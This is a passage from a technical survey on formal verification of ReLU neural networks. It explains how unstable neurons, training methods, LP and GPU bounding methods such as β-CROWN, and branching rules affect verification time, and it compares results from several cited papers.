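| Large convolutional, certified (LP) | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 0.6% | 6.87 | 46.33 |
| Small convolutional, certified (LP) | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 2.5% | 6.57 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 11.4% | 3.14 | 135.74 |
| One hidden layer, certified (semidefinite program) | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 59.5% | 0.00 | 312.43 |
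| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 13.8% | 4.77 | 3.69 |

Tjeng and colleagues found that solving time correlates more strongly with the number of unstable neurons and remaining labels than with the total number of ReLUs. The network with 500 ReLUs took nearly seven times as long as the one with 48,064, although they had about the same number of unstable neurons.

The number of unstable neurons is not a reliable predictor of verification time by itself either. The residual network had more than six times as many as the 500-ReLU network but took about one-twentieth of the time. On average, the verifier could eliminate almost seven labels for the residual network and none for the 500-ReLU one. The residual network's many misclassified images probably also lowered its mean time.

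### The size of the input set

In the first hidden layer, a perturbation of radius r can move a neuron's sum up or down by at most r times the total of its absolute weights. Suppose a neuron has weights 2, −1 and 1, and its sum at the reference input is 0.3. The total is 4, so the bounds are 0.3 − 4r and 0.3 + 4r. The neuron is stable up to r = 0.075 and unstable for any larger radius.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) applies a similar calculation to all layers. Within the linear region around the reference input, every neuron's sum is a linear function of the network's inputs. Dividing the absolute value of each sum at the reference input by the total of the absolute weights in that function gives a distance for each neuron. The smallest of these distances is the largest radius within which every neuron keeps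 its phase. If the input set lies within that radius, one linear program of the kind Bastani and colleagues used covers the whole set.

Robustness tests by Katz and colleagues show how much the radius can affect verification time. They ran Reluplex around several reference inputs on the same aircraft network, which has 300 ReLUs. None of the cases below has an adversarial example, so each time is for a complete proof.

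| Perturbation radius | Time at point 3 (s) | Time at point 5 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 53 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 99 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 436 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 863 | 14,560 |

At point 5, increasing the radius tenfold made the proof take more than 2,400 times as long. Proof time also depends on the box's position. At radius 0.1, the proof took about 17 times as long at point 5 as at point 3.

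An increase in unstable neurons is a plausible cause of the slowdown, because the network, the tool and the answer stayed the same. But this is an inference, since Katz and colleagues do not report the number of unstable neurons for each radius. A wider box also loosens the bounds of neurons that were already unstable, and the times do not show how much each effect contributed.

Reluplex's search depth offers some indirect support. For properties 3 and 4, which cover small input regions, the deepest chain of nested case splits averaged 22 and 21 per network. For the other properties that Reluplex finished, the figures ranged from 44 to 69. All are far below 300, partly because fixing one neuron can settle others. In the two-ReLU network, for example, assuming h₁ is active means v is at least 0, which makes h₂ inactive without another split.

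Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable neurons grew with the radius in all three of the digit classifiers they measured. In the certified network with 4,804 ReLUs, the number rose sharply above a radius of 0.102. That network was designed for a radius of 0.1, so training apparently kept its neurons stable only slightly beyond that radius.

### The effect of training

The two small convolutional networks in the earlier table have identical architectures. The one trained adversarially has 546 unstable neurons and a mean verification time of 136 seconds, while the one with certified training has 121 and a mean time of 3.5 seconds. Certified training probably favours stable neurons because its relaxation overestimates the possible error at unstable ones, so it can lower its estimate by moving a neuron's bounds to one side of zero.

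Tjeng and colleagues also trained the small architecture for larger radii. At a radius of 0.4, the certified network had only 173 unstable neurons on average, and verification took 5.07 seconds per image. But its error on unaltered images was 26.13%, compared with 1.89% for the network trained for a radius of 0.1. Training can keep neurons stable over a larger input set, but the resulting network may be much less accurate.

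Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, included networks with no robustness training. They ran Tjeng and colleagues' code on digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, using a 1,000-machine cluster and a one-hour solver limit. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies somewhere within the radius. The gap between its lower and upper bounds is the share of images that the solver left undecided.

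| Training | Radius | Error on unaltered images | Lower bound on robust error | Upper bound on robust error | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16% | 13.48% | 3.32% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 28.24% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 94.04% | 40.67% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.18% | 5.78% | 1.60% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.11% | 11.38% | 5.27% |
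| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 18.12% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 0% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 36.33% | 0% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 59.85% | 0% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% | 83.17% | 0% |

Each of these networks has only 200 ReLUs. The solver settled every image for the networks with certified training, but left about two in five undecided for the normally trained network at radius 0.05. Adversarial training helped less than certified training, so making a network more robust does not by itself make it easy to verify.

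Salman and colleagues compare error rates here, not numbers of unstable neurons, so the stability explanation relies on the counts from Tjeng and colleagues. The certified network for radius 0.1 also made about twice as many errors on unaltered images as the normal one, and the networks for larger radii made far more.

The choice of training method still seems to matter. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) compares standard training with five robust methods on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. The share of neurons that stay stable across several queries at once differs greatly between training methods, layers and datasets.

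### Training specifically for stable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, made stability an explicit goal of training. The number of unstable neurons is not a usable penalty, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same and so gives the training no direction. They instead added a smooth penalty for each neuron:

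−tanh(1 + u·l).

The penalty is close to −1 when both bounds are clearly on the same side of zero, since u·l is then large and positive. It rises toward 1 as the bounds move far apart on opposite sides of zero and u·l becomes large and negative. For an unstable neuron, the area of the triangle relaxation is −u·l/2, so reducing the penalty tightens the relaxation even before the neuron becomes stable.

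The training computes u and l with interval arithmetic, which finds every unstable neuron but can also count stable ones as unstable. In the third layer of the digit classifiers, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by up to 128.5%. An improved version reduced the overestimate to less than 36.8%, but used more memory and training time.

Before adding the penalty, Xiao and colleagues made the networks sparser, so that more of their weights were zero. The table shows the effect of each step at radius 0.1 with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier.

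| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images proved robust | Mean solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970.43 |
| Also penalising the absolute size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 21.99 |
| Also setting small weights to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.71 |
| Also pruning ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.43 |

The first row comes from only 100 images with a time limit of one hour each, while the other rows use a limit of 120 seconds. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain from sparsity to smaller linear programs. Narrower neuron bounds probably contributed too, because the absolute values of a neuron's weights determine how far its sum can move.

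Adding the stability penalty then reduced the mean time to 0.49 seconds, about 13 times faster than the last row, and raised the share of images proved robust to 94.33%. Across the experiments, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. The steps in the table lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points before the stability penalty was added. Xiao and colleagues say the full method maintains state-of-the-art accuracy on handwritten digits, but Salman and colleagues say it compromises the network's performance.

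Comparison with the results of Tjeng and colleagues suggests that the trade-off depends on the task. On digits at radius 0.3, Xiao and colleagues proved 80.68% of images robust, compared with 75.81% for the large certified network. On colour photographs at radius 2/255, they proved 45.93% robust, compared with 49.80% for a certified network. The architectures may also explain part of these differences.

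Croce and colleagues pursued a similar goal with a penalty that pushes away from each training image both the boundaries of its linear region and the boundary where the predicted label changes. They explain that many verification methods, including the MILP verifier, work well only if small changes to the image leave most neurons in the same phase.

### Newer penalties and fewer binary variables

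Two later methods measure instability differently. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses the slope of the triangle's upper side, u/(u − l). Its penalty moves this slope away from ½ and towards 0 or 1, the slopes of an inactive and an active ReLU. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) penalises each unstable neuron's distance to stability, the smaller of |l| and u. This penalty is meant to make networks easier to include in larger optimisation problems, where each unstable neuron also adds a binary variable.

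The table applies the three measures to neurons with different bounds.

| Bounds on the sum | −tanh(1 + u·l) | Distance to stability | Slope of the upper side |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 to 2 | −0.664 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 to 2 | −0.964 | 0 | 1 |

For the neuron with bounds −2 and 2, the tanh penalty is close to its maximum, where its curve is almost flat, so it provides only a weak training signal for making the neuron stable. The distance to stability falls at a constant rate as the nearer bound approaches zero, so it provides a steadier signal.

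All of these methods are meant to reduce the number of unstable neurons. *SART* (2026) argues that a verifier can also use fewer binary variables than there are unstable neurons. In the two-ReLU network, for example, both neurons are unstable when v runs from −1 to 1, but their sums are v and −v, so one is active when the other is inactive. A single binary variable can describe both phases, with a for h₁ and 1 − a for h₂.

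## The cost of a single linear program

Reducing the number of binary variables shortens the search, but an LP-based verifier must still solve at least one linear program for every remaining subproblem. Bunel and colleagues describe the time spent solving these programs as a bottleneck that can grow significantly with network size. They kept the networks in their convolutional test sets fairly small, partly so that slow LPs would not obscure the differences between branching rules. Many newer verifiers avoid the bottleneck by replacing the LP solver with a calculation that needs much less compute and can reach the same bound.

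### What makes a linear program large

The LP relaxation of a network has one variable for each input and two for each neuron (its sum and its output). One equation defines each sum, and the triangle relaxation adds three inequalities for each unstable neuron. A solver stores only the nonzero coefficients, and nearly all of these are the network's weights. The size of the program can therefore depend more on the number of connections between layers than on the number of neurons.

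Two digit classifiers that Salman and colleagues tested have similar numbers of ReLUs but very different numbers of coefficients. One is convolutional and has the same layer sizes as the 4,804-ReLU classifier from the previous sections. The other has nine fully connected layers of 500 ReLUs each. The table assumes that every neuron is unstable.

| | Convolutional | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
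| ReLUs | 4,804 | 4,500 |
| Variables | 10,392 | 9,784 |
| Equations | 4,804 | 4,500 |
| Inequalities for the ReLUs | 14,412 | 13,500 |
| Coefficients from weights | about 608,000 | 2,392,000 |

In the convolutional network, each ReLU in the second layer depends on only 256 outputs of the first. If the two layers were fully connected, the LP would have about 7.5 million coefficients.

A general LP solver still does not get the full benefit of convolution. The second layer has only 8,192 different weights, but it applies them at 49 positions, so that layer alone adds about 401,000 coefficients to the LP. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues note in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) that off-the-shelf solvers discard the structure of the problem.

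Depth increases the solving time because the LP for one neuron includes the constraints for every earlier layer. Salman and colleagues found that the average solving time rose as networks became wider or deeper. On networks that classify colour photographs, it also rose from one layer to the next.

### Simplex, interior-point and first-order solvers

The solving time also depends on the algorithm and on whether it can reuse an earlier solution.

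| Method | Main work in each step | Restart from an earlier solution | Use of a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | moves to a neighbouring corner of the feasible region | very effective after a small change | difficult |
| Interior-point | solves a large system of linear equations | usually of little help | possible, but less natural |
| First-order | multiplies the coefficient matrix by a vector | possible | well suited |

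The simplex method benefits most from restarts. When a verifier splits a neuron, it adds constraints but leaves the objective unchanged, so a version called dual simplex can continue from the previous solution. When the verifier moves to another neuron in the same layer, only the objective changes, so the previous solution still satisfies all the constraints and ordinary simplex can continue from it. For example, *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) bounded nine outputs per image with Gurobi and started each LP from the solution of the one before.

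Interior-point methods usually need far fewer steps than simplex, but each step involves all the constraints at once, which requires a lot of computation when the network is dense. First-order methods need the least computation per step and avoid solving systems of equations, but they may take thousands of steps to reach high accuracy.

### Two linear programs for every neuron

To get the tightest neuron bounds that the triangle relaxation allows, a verifier solves two LPs per neuron. It must work through the layers in order, because the bounds for one layer define the triangles in the next layer's LPs.

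Consider a network with 10,000 neurons in ten fully connected layers of 1,000:

1. The first layer needs no LPs if the inputs vary independently.
2. The other nine layers need 9 × 1,000 × 2 = 18,000 LPs.
3. An LP for the second layer contains 1,000 earlier ReLUs, and one for the tenth layer contains 9,000. The average is 5,000.
4. At 10 seconds per LP, the bounds for one image take 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours, on one processor.

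Doubling the depth roughly doubles both the number of LPs and their average size, so the total solving time increases about fourfold if the time per LP grows only in proportion to its number of coefficients. Under the same assumption, doubling the width increases the total about eightfold, because it doubles the number of LPs and quadruples the number of weights in each.

Salman and colleagues give a similar estimate. They assume 10,000 LPs per image, 10 seconds per LP and ten images, and get about 11 days for one network. They count one LP per neuron, but their procedure computes both an upper and a lower bound, so the actual figure could be twice as high.

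The progressive tightening of Tjeng and colleagues avoids many of these LPs.

### The LP-ALL experiment

Salman and colleagues instead solved every LP exactly to find out how good the triangle relaxation could be. Their method, LP-ALL, bounds every neuron with two LPs and then solves one more for each rival label.

LPs within a layer are independent, so "A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" ran them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The paper's roughly 100 million jobs took more than 22 CPU-years, or about 7 seconds per job. It used ECOS, an interior-point solver that it reports was the fastest open-source option for this task. A commercial simplex solver with restarts might have taken less time.

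LPs tended to take longer to solve for networks trained to be robust than for normally trained ones, the opposite of the pattern for MILPs. Salman and colleagues suggest that this was because their code did not simplify the LPs for stable neurons.

They compared LP-ALL with a greedy method that computes all its bounds without an LP solver, and with the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The table gives the upper bound each method proved on the robust error of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Lower is better.

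| Training | Radius | Greedy method | LP-ALL | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 13.48% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 75.85% | 65.70% | 48.67% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 33.09% | 23.29% | 11.38% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 34.37% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% |

For the normally trained network at radius 0.02, exact LP solutions closed about two-fifths of the gap between the greedy method and the MILP. At least 12.93% of the test images were robust according to the MILP, but LP-ALL could not certify them.

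LP-ALL had already found the best bound that the relaxation allows for those images, so a faster or more accurate LP solver would not have helped. Salman and colleagues call this limit a "convex relaxation barrier". They also proved that taking the Lagrangian dual of the original problem does not overcome it, because for ReLU networks the dual gives exactly the same bound.

The barrier applies to a single relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. A verifier can do better by splitting neurons or by relaxing several together. The barrier also matters less when training has made the relaxation more accurate, as the certified networks show.

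### Exact neuron bounds and exact final bounds

In another experiment, Salman and colleagues separated the benefit of exact neuron bounds from that of an exact final LP by testing an intermediate method, LP-LAST. It bounds the neurons greedily and uses the LP solver only for the final comparison between labels, so it solves nine LPs for each radius tested instead of thousands.

The table gives the mean radius that each method could certify on ten digit images. The last column gives the mean radius at which an attack found an adversarial example, so the true robustness radius lies between the certified radius and the attack radius.

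| Network | Training | Greedy method | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Normal | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | Certified | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |
| Nine layers of 500 ReLUs | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 |

On the nine-layer network, LP-LAST raised the certified radius by only 6%, while LP-ALL raised it by 37%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the neuron bounds, which also take the most computation. The attack still succeeded only at a radius more than four times the one LP-ALL certified.

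The small differences in the table are imprecise because the search for the radius in LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the greedy result. On the certified network, both methods gained exactly 5%, so the experiment cannot show which was better there.

### One backward pass

Bound propagation computes bounds without an LP solver. One widely used version, CROWN, starts from the neuron or output of interest and works back to the inputs. To find an upper bound, it does the following:

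1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the outputs of the preceding layer.
2. Replace each ReLU output with a linear function of its sum. If the output's coefficient is positive, use the upper side of the triangle. If it is negative, use a line that lies below the ReLU.
3. Replace each sum with its weighted combination of outputs from the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
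5. Set each input to the end of its range that makes the result largest.

The linear lower bound on an unstable ReLU is y ≥ αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. A stable ReLU needs no approximation.

As an example, take the sum t from the previous section, with v between −1 and 1:

t = h₂ − h₁ + h₃ − 1.25,

where h₁ = max(v, 0), h₂ = max(−v, 0) and h₃ = v + 1. Its true value is always −0.25, and the LP's upper bound is 0.25.

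In a backward pass, h₂ has a positive coefficient, so we replace it with its upper limit, (1 − v)/2. The coefficient of h₁ is negative, so we replace h₁ with αv. This gives

t ≤ (1 − v)/2 − αv + (v + 1) − 1.25 = 0.25 + (0.5 − α)v.

For v between −1 and 1, the largest value is 0.25 + |0.5 − α|. This bound is 0.75 when α is 0 or 1, and 0.25 when α is 0.5, which equals the LP's bound.

Early methods chose α by a fixed rule. Later methods improve it by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing it in the direction that tightens the bound.

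Each step of a backward pass is a matrix multiplication (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, *GEAR*, 2026), so a GPU can process many neurons and many subproblems together. For the network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, bounding every neuron once takes about 90 billion multiplications. Ignoring the time to move data, a GPU that performs ten trillion per second could finish in about a hundredth of a second, compared with 50 hours for the LPs. The bounds will usually be looser than those from the LPs unless the verifier also spends time improving the values of α.

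### Why this is a way of solving the LP

Every linear program has a dual, a second LP whose variables are multipliers for the constraints of the first. Multiplying each inequality by a non-negative number and adding the results gives a new inequality that must also hold. Solving the dual finds the multipliers that give the tightest bound on the first LP's optimum. If the first LP is feasible and has a finite optimum, this bound equals the optimum.

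The backward pass adds up inequalities in this way. The triangle has two lower sides, h₁ ≥ v and h₁ ≥ 0. Adding α times the first to (1 − α) times the second gives h₁ ≥ αv, so α determines how much weight each side receives. Salman and colleagues show that several propagation methods amount to choosing dual variables greedily, one layer at a time.

A verifier can stop improving the multipliers at any time and still have a valid bound. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives this as a reason why dual methods can scale to larger networks. Stopping early on the original LP generally doesn't give a valid bound, because the best solution found so far may be far from the true maximum.

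### Adding the split constraints

In branch and bound, an ordinary backward pass ignores part of the information in a split. Suppose the verifier splits h₁ in the example and considers the active case, so h₁ = v and v ≥ 0. The pass now gives

t ≤ 0.25 − 0.5v.

The final step still lets v range from −1 to 1, although the active case excludes negative values. It uses v = −1 and returns a bound of 0.75, which is worse than the bound of 0.25 before the split.

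Wang, Zhang and colleagues solved this problem in *Beta-CROWN* (2021) by adding a multiplier, β, for each split. Since v ≥ 0 in the active case, adding βv to the right-hand side keeps the inequality valid for any β ≥ 0:

t ≤ 0.25 + (β − 0.5)v.

With β = 0.5, the bound is 0.25 again. This is also the optimum of the LP for the active case if the verifier keeps the old bounds for h₂.

The verifier can also recompute the bounds for h₂. Its sum is −v, and with β = 1 the upper bound becomes −v + v = 0. That makes h₂ inactive, so t is exactly −0.25. In the other case, the same calculation makes h₂ active and t is again −0.25, so t is negative in both subproblems.

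Wang and colleagues prove that their method, β-CROWN, gives exactly the optimum of the LP with split constraints when the neuron bounds are fixed and α and β take their best values. β-CROWN can get a tighter result than that LP by also improving the neuron bounds, as the example shows. An LP method that recomputed those bounds exactly would improve too, but it would need much more computation, as already described.

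The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect impossible subproblems. If no input satisfies all the chosen phases in the relaxation, the dual bound can grow without limit, so the verifier can discard the subproblem once the bound passes the required threshold. Earlier verifiers based on CROWN needed an LP solver for this check to guarantee a complete search.

Recomputing every neuron bound in every subproblem is slow, even without LPs. In an example from *Clip-and-Verify*, a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full set of backward passes can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Existing tools therefore usually compute the neuron bounds once and improve only the final bound during the search. *Clip-and-Verify* instead uses the split constraints to shrink the input box and reuses the linear functions from the first pass. This takes 0.3 seconds in the same example.

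### Measured speed-ups

Wang and colleagues compared bounding methods on three networks that classify colour photographs, with 100 queries per network and a one-hour limit. The three methods in the table use the same rule for choosing which neuron to split. "Lagrangian decomposition" is the GPU method of Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, which works on the dual of the triangle relaxation. The last column is the mean time divided by the mean number of branches.

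| Network | Bounding method | Mean time (s) | Timed out | Mean branches | Seconds per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | LP solver | 2,367.78 | 36% | 1,021 | 2.3 |
| Base | Lagrangian decomposition | 807.91 | 20% | 195,480 | 0.004 |
| Base | β-CROWN | 226.06 | 6% | 509,609 | 0.0004 |
| Wide | LP solver | 2,871.14 | 49% | 813 | 3.5 |
| Wide | Lagrangian decomposition | 505.65 | 10% | 74,203 | 0.007 |
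| Wide | β-CROWN | 118.26 | 3% | 217,691 | 0.0005 |
| Deep | LP solver | 2,750.75 | 39% | 401 | 6.9 |
| Deep | Lagrangian decomposition | 266.28 | 4% | 12,723 | 0.02 |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 6.12 | 0% | 205 | 0.03 |

On the base network, β-CROWN processed each branch about 5,000 times as fast as the LP-based method, but its mean total time was only about 10 times shorter. The timeouts explain part of the difference, because an LP run that would have taken many hours counts as one hour. On the deep network, β-CROWN needed few branches, so start-up time probably accounts for much of the time per branch.

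The comparison also reflects different hardware, since β-CROWN ran on a GPU and the LP solver on a CPU. The figures for the older methods come from those methods' own papers. Wang and colleagues report speed-ups of two to three orders of magnitude over CPU-based verifiers, based on how many queries each tool solves over time.

Another test used easier LPs, which contain only the input variables. *Clip-and-Verify* uses them to bound linear functions of the inputs, subject to the constraints from earlier splits. With one constraint, it finds the exact answer by sorting the possible values of a single multiplier. With several, it improves one multiplier at a time. A round of these calculations took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten dual-simplex steps per LP. The mean errors were similar (0.00085 and 0.0007).

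Solvers can still be worthwhile on small networks. For some fully connected digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time budget on MILPs that tightened neuron bounds, then used β-CROWN for the search.

### Linear-programming solvers on GPUs

Recent GPU solvers have made LPs faster to solve, but they have not replaced bound propagation as the main bounding method for ReLU verification. Most of these solvers build on PDLP, a first-order solver based on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG).

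PDHG keeps a trial solution and a set of multipliers. Each step changes the solution to improve the objective and reduce constraint violations, clips the variables to their bounds, and then adjusts the multipliers according to the remaining violations. A step requires two multiplications by the coefficient matrix. According to *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026), versions of PDLP are now available in several established solvers, including Gurobi and HiGHS.

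First-order solvers have a reputation for low accuracy, although *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports strong results for PDLP. The newer solver in *H-PDLP* (2026) is competitive with other CPU and GPU solvers but still falls short in places, mainly when higher accuracy is required. A rough solution can be enough for verification, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound if the verifier evaluates it correctly. Inaccurate multipliers only loosen the bound.

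*Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test on neural networks. When a verifier tightens many bounds over the same relaxation, the LPs have identical constraints and differ only in their objectives. Blin and colleagues solve them together on a GPU by multiplying one matrix by another. On a scheduling problem, these multiplications took the same time for a batch of 512 LPs as for a batch of 32.

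On neural-network verification problems, the method was on average 25.7 times as fast as Gurobi's dual simplex solving the LPs one at a time. Blin and colleagues equate this to about 26 CPU cores working in parallel with no loss of efficiency. At the same ratio, Salman and colleagues' 22 CPU-years of LPs would take about ten months on one GPU, although they used a different solver and different networks.

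To keep the bounds safe, Blin and colleagues required high accuracy for the multipliers and loosened every result by a small margin. They tested bound tightening before the search, not complete verification, and did not compare against bound propagation. In a separate test on general MILPs, simplex on 28 CPU cores, limited to 200 steps per LP, was still faster on many problems.

Two other projects use GPU LP methods inside branch and bound, but neither is a neural-network verifier. *B³-PWL* (2026) solves batches of LPs as the core of its search for piecewise-linear optimisation, a class that includes problems on ReLU networks. Zhou and colleagues' solver for general nonlinear problems relies mainly on bound propagation and uses PDHG only to suggest multipliers, from which it computes the bound directly. This gives a looser bound for each subproblem but lets the solver process thousands of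 them at once.

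## How many subproblems the search must solve

If every split leaves both halves open, each level of the search doubles the number of subproblems, so bounding them a thousand times faster lets the search go only about ten levels deeper (2^10 = 1,024). The size of network a verifier can handle therefore also depends on how early the search can discard subproblems.

### How fast the tree grows

Each split replaces one open subproblem with two, and the relaxation may then rule out neither half, one or both. The table gives the approximate number of subproblems open after 20 levels, depending on how many halves the relaxation rules out per split on average.

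| Halves left open per split | Subproblems open after 20 levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,048,576 |
| 1.5 | 3,325 |
| 1.2 | 38 |
| 1 | 1 |

A slightly tighter relaxation can therefore make the tree far smaller. Splitting one neuron can also fix others as active or inactive, as it often did in Reluplex's runs on the aircraft networks, and this makes the tree shallower.

### A good and a bad first split

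Take the two neurons h₁ = max(v, 0) and h₂ = max(−v, 0) from the earlier examples, and add a second input q and a third neuron g = max(q, 0). Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the output is

w = h₂ − h₁ + v + 0.2g − 0.1q.

The first three terms always cancel, and the last two add to 0.1|q|, so w never exceeds 0.1. The query is whether w can reach 0.3. The triangle relaxation allows h₂ = 0.5 and h₁ = 0 at v = 0, which gives a bound of 0.6, so the verifier has to split.

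Splitting h₂ answers the query. If h₂ is active, it equals −v and cancels the term v. If it is inactive, v is at least 0, and h₁ cancels v because h₁ ≥ v. The bound falls to 0.1 in both halves.

Splitting g achieves nothing. The bound remains 0.6 in both halves, and the verifier then has to split h₂ twice, once in each.

Splitting h₁ works only if the verifier then recomputes the other bounds. The new bounds determine whether h₂ is active or inactive in each half. If the verifier keeps the old bounds for h₂, both halves stay at 0.6.

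| Order of splits | Neuron bounds after each split | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| h₂ | kept or recomputed | 3 |
| h₁ | recomputed | 3 |
| h₁, then h₂ | kept | 7 |
| g, then h₂ | kept or recomputed | 7 |
| g, then h₁, then h₂ | kept | 15 |

Suppose there are ten neurons like g, each with its own input and with weights too small to change the answer. A search that splits all ten before h₂ solves 4,095 linear programs instead of 3.

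### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

A verifier can also halve the range of an input. In the example, cutting the range of v at 0 settles both h₁ and h₂. Bunel and colleagues tested two rules for choosing which input to halve. The simpler one, BaB, picks the input with the widest range. The other, BaBSB, tries every input with a fast bounding method and picks the one whose worse half has the best bound.

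On 188 queries about the aircraft networks, BaBSB solved 98.4% within an hour each, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. Part of this gap may come from the LP solver, because Reluplex used a free one and BaBSB used Gurobi. BaB and BaBSB, by contrast, differ only in how they choose which input to split. On a subset of 20 queries, BaBSB's choice reduced the number of subproblems by about a factor of ten.

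Bunel and colleagues also tried splitting the first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that had one, which performed about as well as halving the widest input. Recomputing the neuron bounds mattered more than the choice of split. Their ReLU-splitting version, which recomputes the bounds, took 1.69 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Ehlers's tool Planet, which also splits ReLUs but doesn't rebuild its relaxation. Their version still solved significantly more queries than Planet because it needed far fewer subproblems.

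Splitting inputs works poorly on images. Halving all five inputs of an aircraft network once gives 32 boxes, but halving all 784 pixels of a digit image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. BaBSB, an input-splitting method, would need two bound calculations per pixel, or 1,568 in total, to choose a single split. On digit classifiers, it solved far fewer of the easy queries than Gurobi did with the MILP encoding.

### Scoring every neuron in one pass

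For larger networks, Bunel and colleagues developed BaBSR, which scores every unstable ReLU and splits the one with the highest score. The score estimates how much the relaxation of that neuron loosens the final bound. For a neuron with bounds l and u, its main term is

c × u|l|/(u − l),

where c is the coefficient of the neuron's output in the backward pass, or zero if the pass uses the lower side of the triangle. The fraction is the height of the triangle's upper side where the neuron's sum is zero. A second term accounts for the neuron's bias. One backward pass supplies the coefficients for all the neurons, so the cost of a decision hardly depends on how many candidates there are.

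In the example, every neuron has bounds −1 and 1, so the height is 0.5. The scores are 0.5 for h₂, 0.1 for g and 0 for h₁, so BaBSR correctly splits h₂. But the scores are only rough estimates, because they leave out the effect of a split on other neurons. Splitting g gains nothing even though its score is positive, and splitting h₁, which scores zero, can work as well as splitting h₂.

This weakness also appeared in the experiments. Bunel and colleagues built a set of small networks in which neurons in the same layer were strongly correlated. On these networks, BaBSR was one of the two worst methods that split ReLUs, and Gurobi performed best. A version that used an LP solver to update one layer after each split did better than BaBSR.

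On digit classifiers, BaBSR performed better than Gurobi overall. It was ahead at every level of difficulty on the network with 4,804 ReLUs, but Gurobi was slightly ahead on the hardest queries for the network with 1,226. Bunel and colleagues suggest that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. Each LP for the smaller network took only 0.17 seconds, so the search could get deep enough for this to matter.

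### Lookahead branching

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, spend more time on each choice by trying out splits before committing to one:

1. Use a quick score to select 10 or 15 candidate neurons.
2. Fix each candidate in its active phase and then in its inactive phase, and recompute the bounds.
3. In both cases, use an ordinary rule to choose a second neuron and split that too.
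4. Combine the results from the four cases into one score, and split the candidate with the highest score.

This lookahead takes six bound calculations per candidate, or 60 for ten candidates. Davis and colleagues therefore use it only for the first five levels, where a poor choice duplicates the most work. Filtered smart branching (FSB), an established rule, looks ahead at every level, but only by one split.

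One of their scores is based on how many other neurons a split settles. A split that settles *a* neurons in one half and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Settling five in each half scores 2.3, while nine in one and one in the other scores 0.8. The formula favours balanced splits because one hard half can take up most of the search.

Trial splits can also fix a neuron's state for the whole search, because a neuron that is inactive in both halves of a split is inactive for every input. For example, the sum t from the earlier sections is negative in both halves of a split on h₁, so a neuron that applies ReLU to t never needs to be split.

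Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in two verifiers. In Marabou, which runs on CPUs, the largest gain was on the NAP benchmark, where adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47, a 57% increase. This result depends heavily on one depth setting, since changing it from 5 to 4 or 6 lowered the number solved to 36. Across all 2,355 Marabou queries, lookahead raised the number solved from 1,192 to 1,228, a 3% increase.

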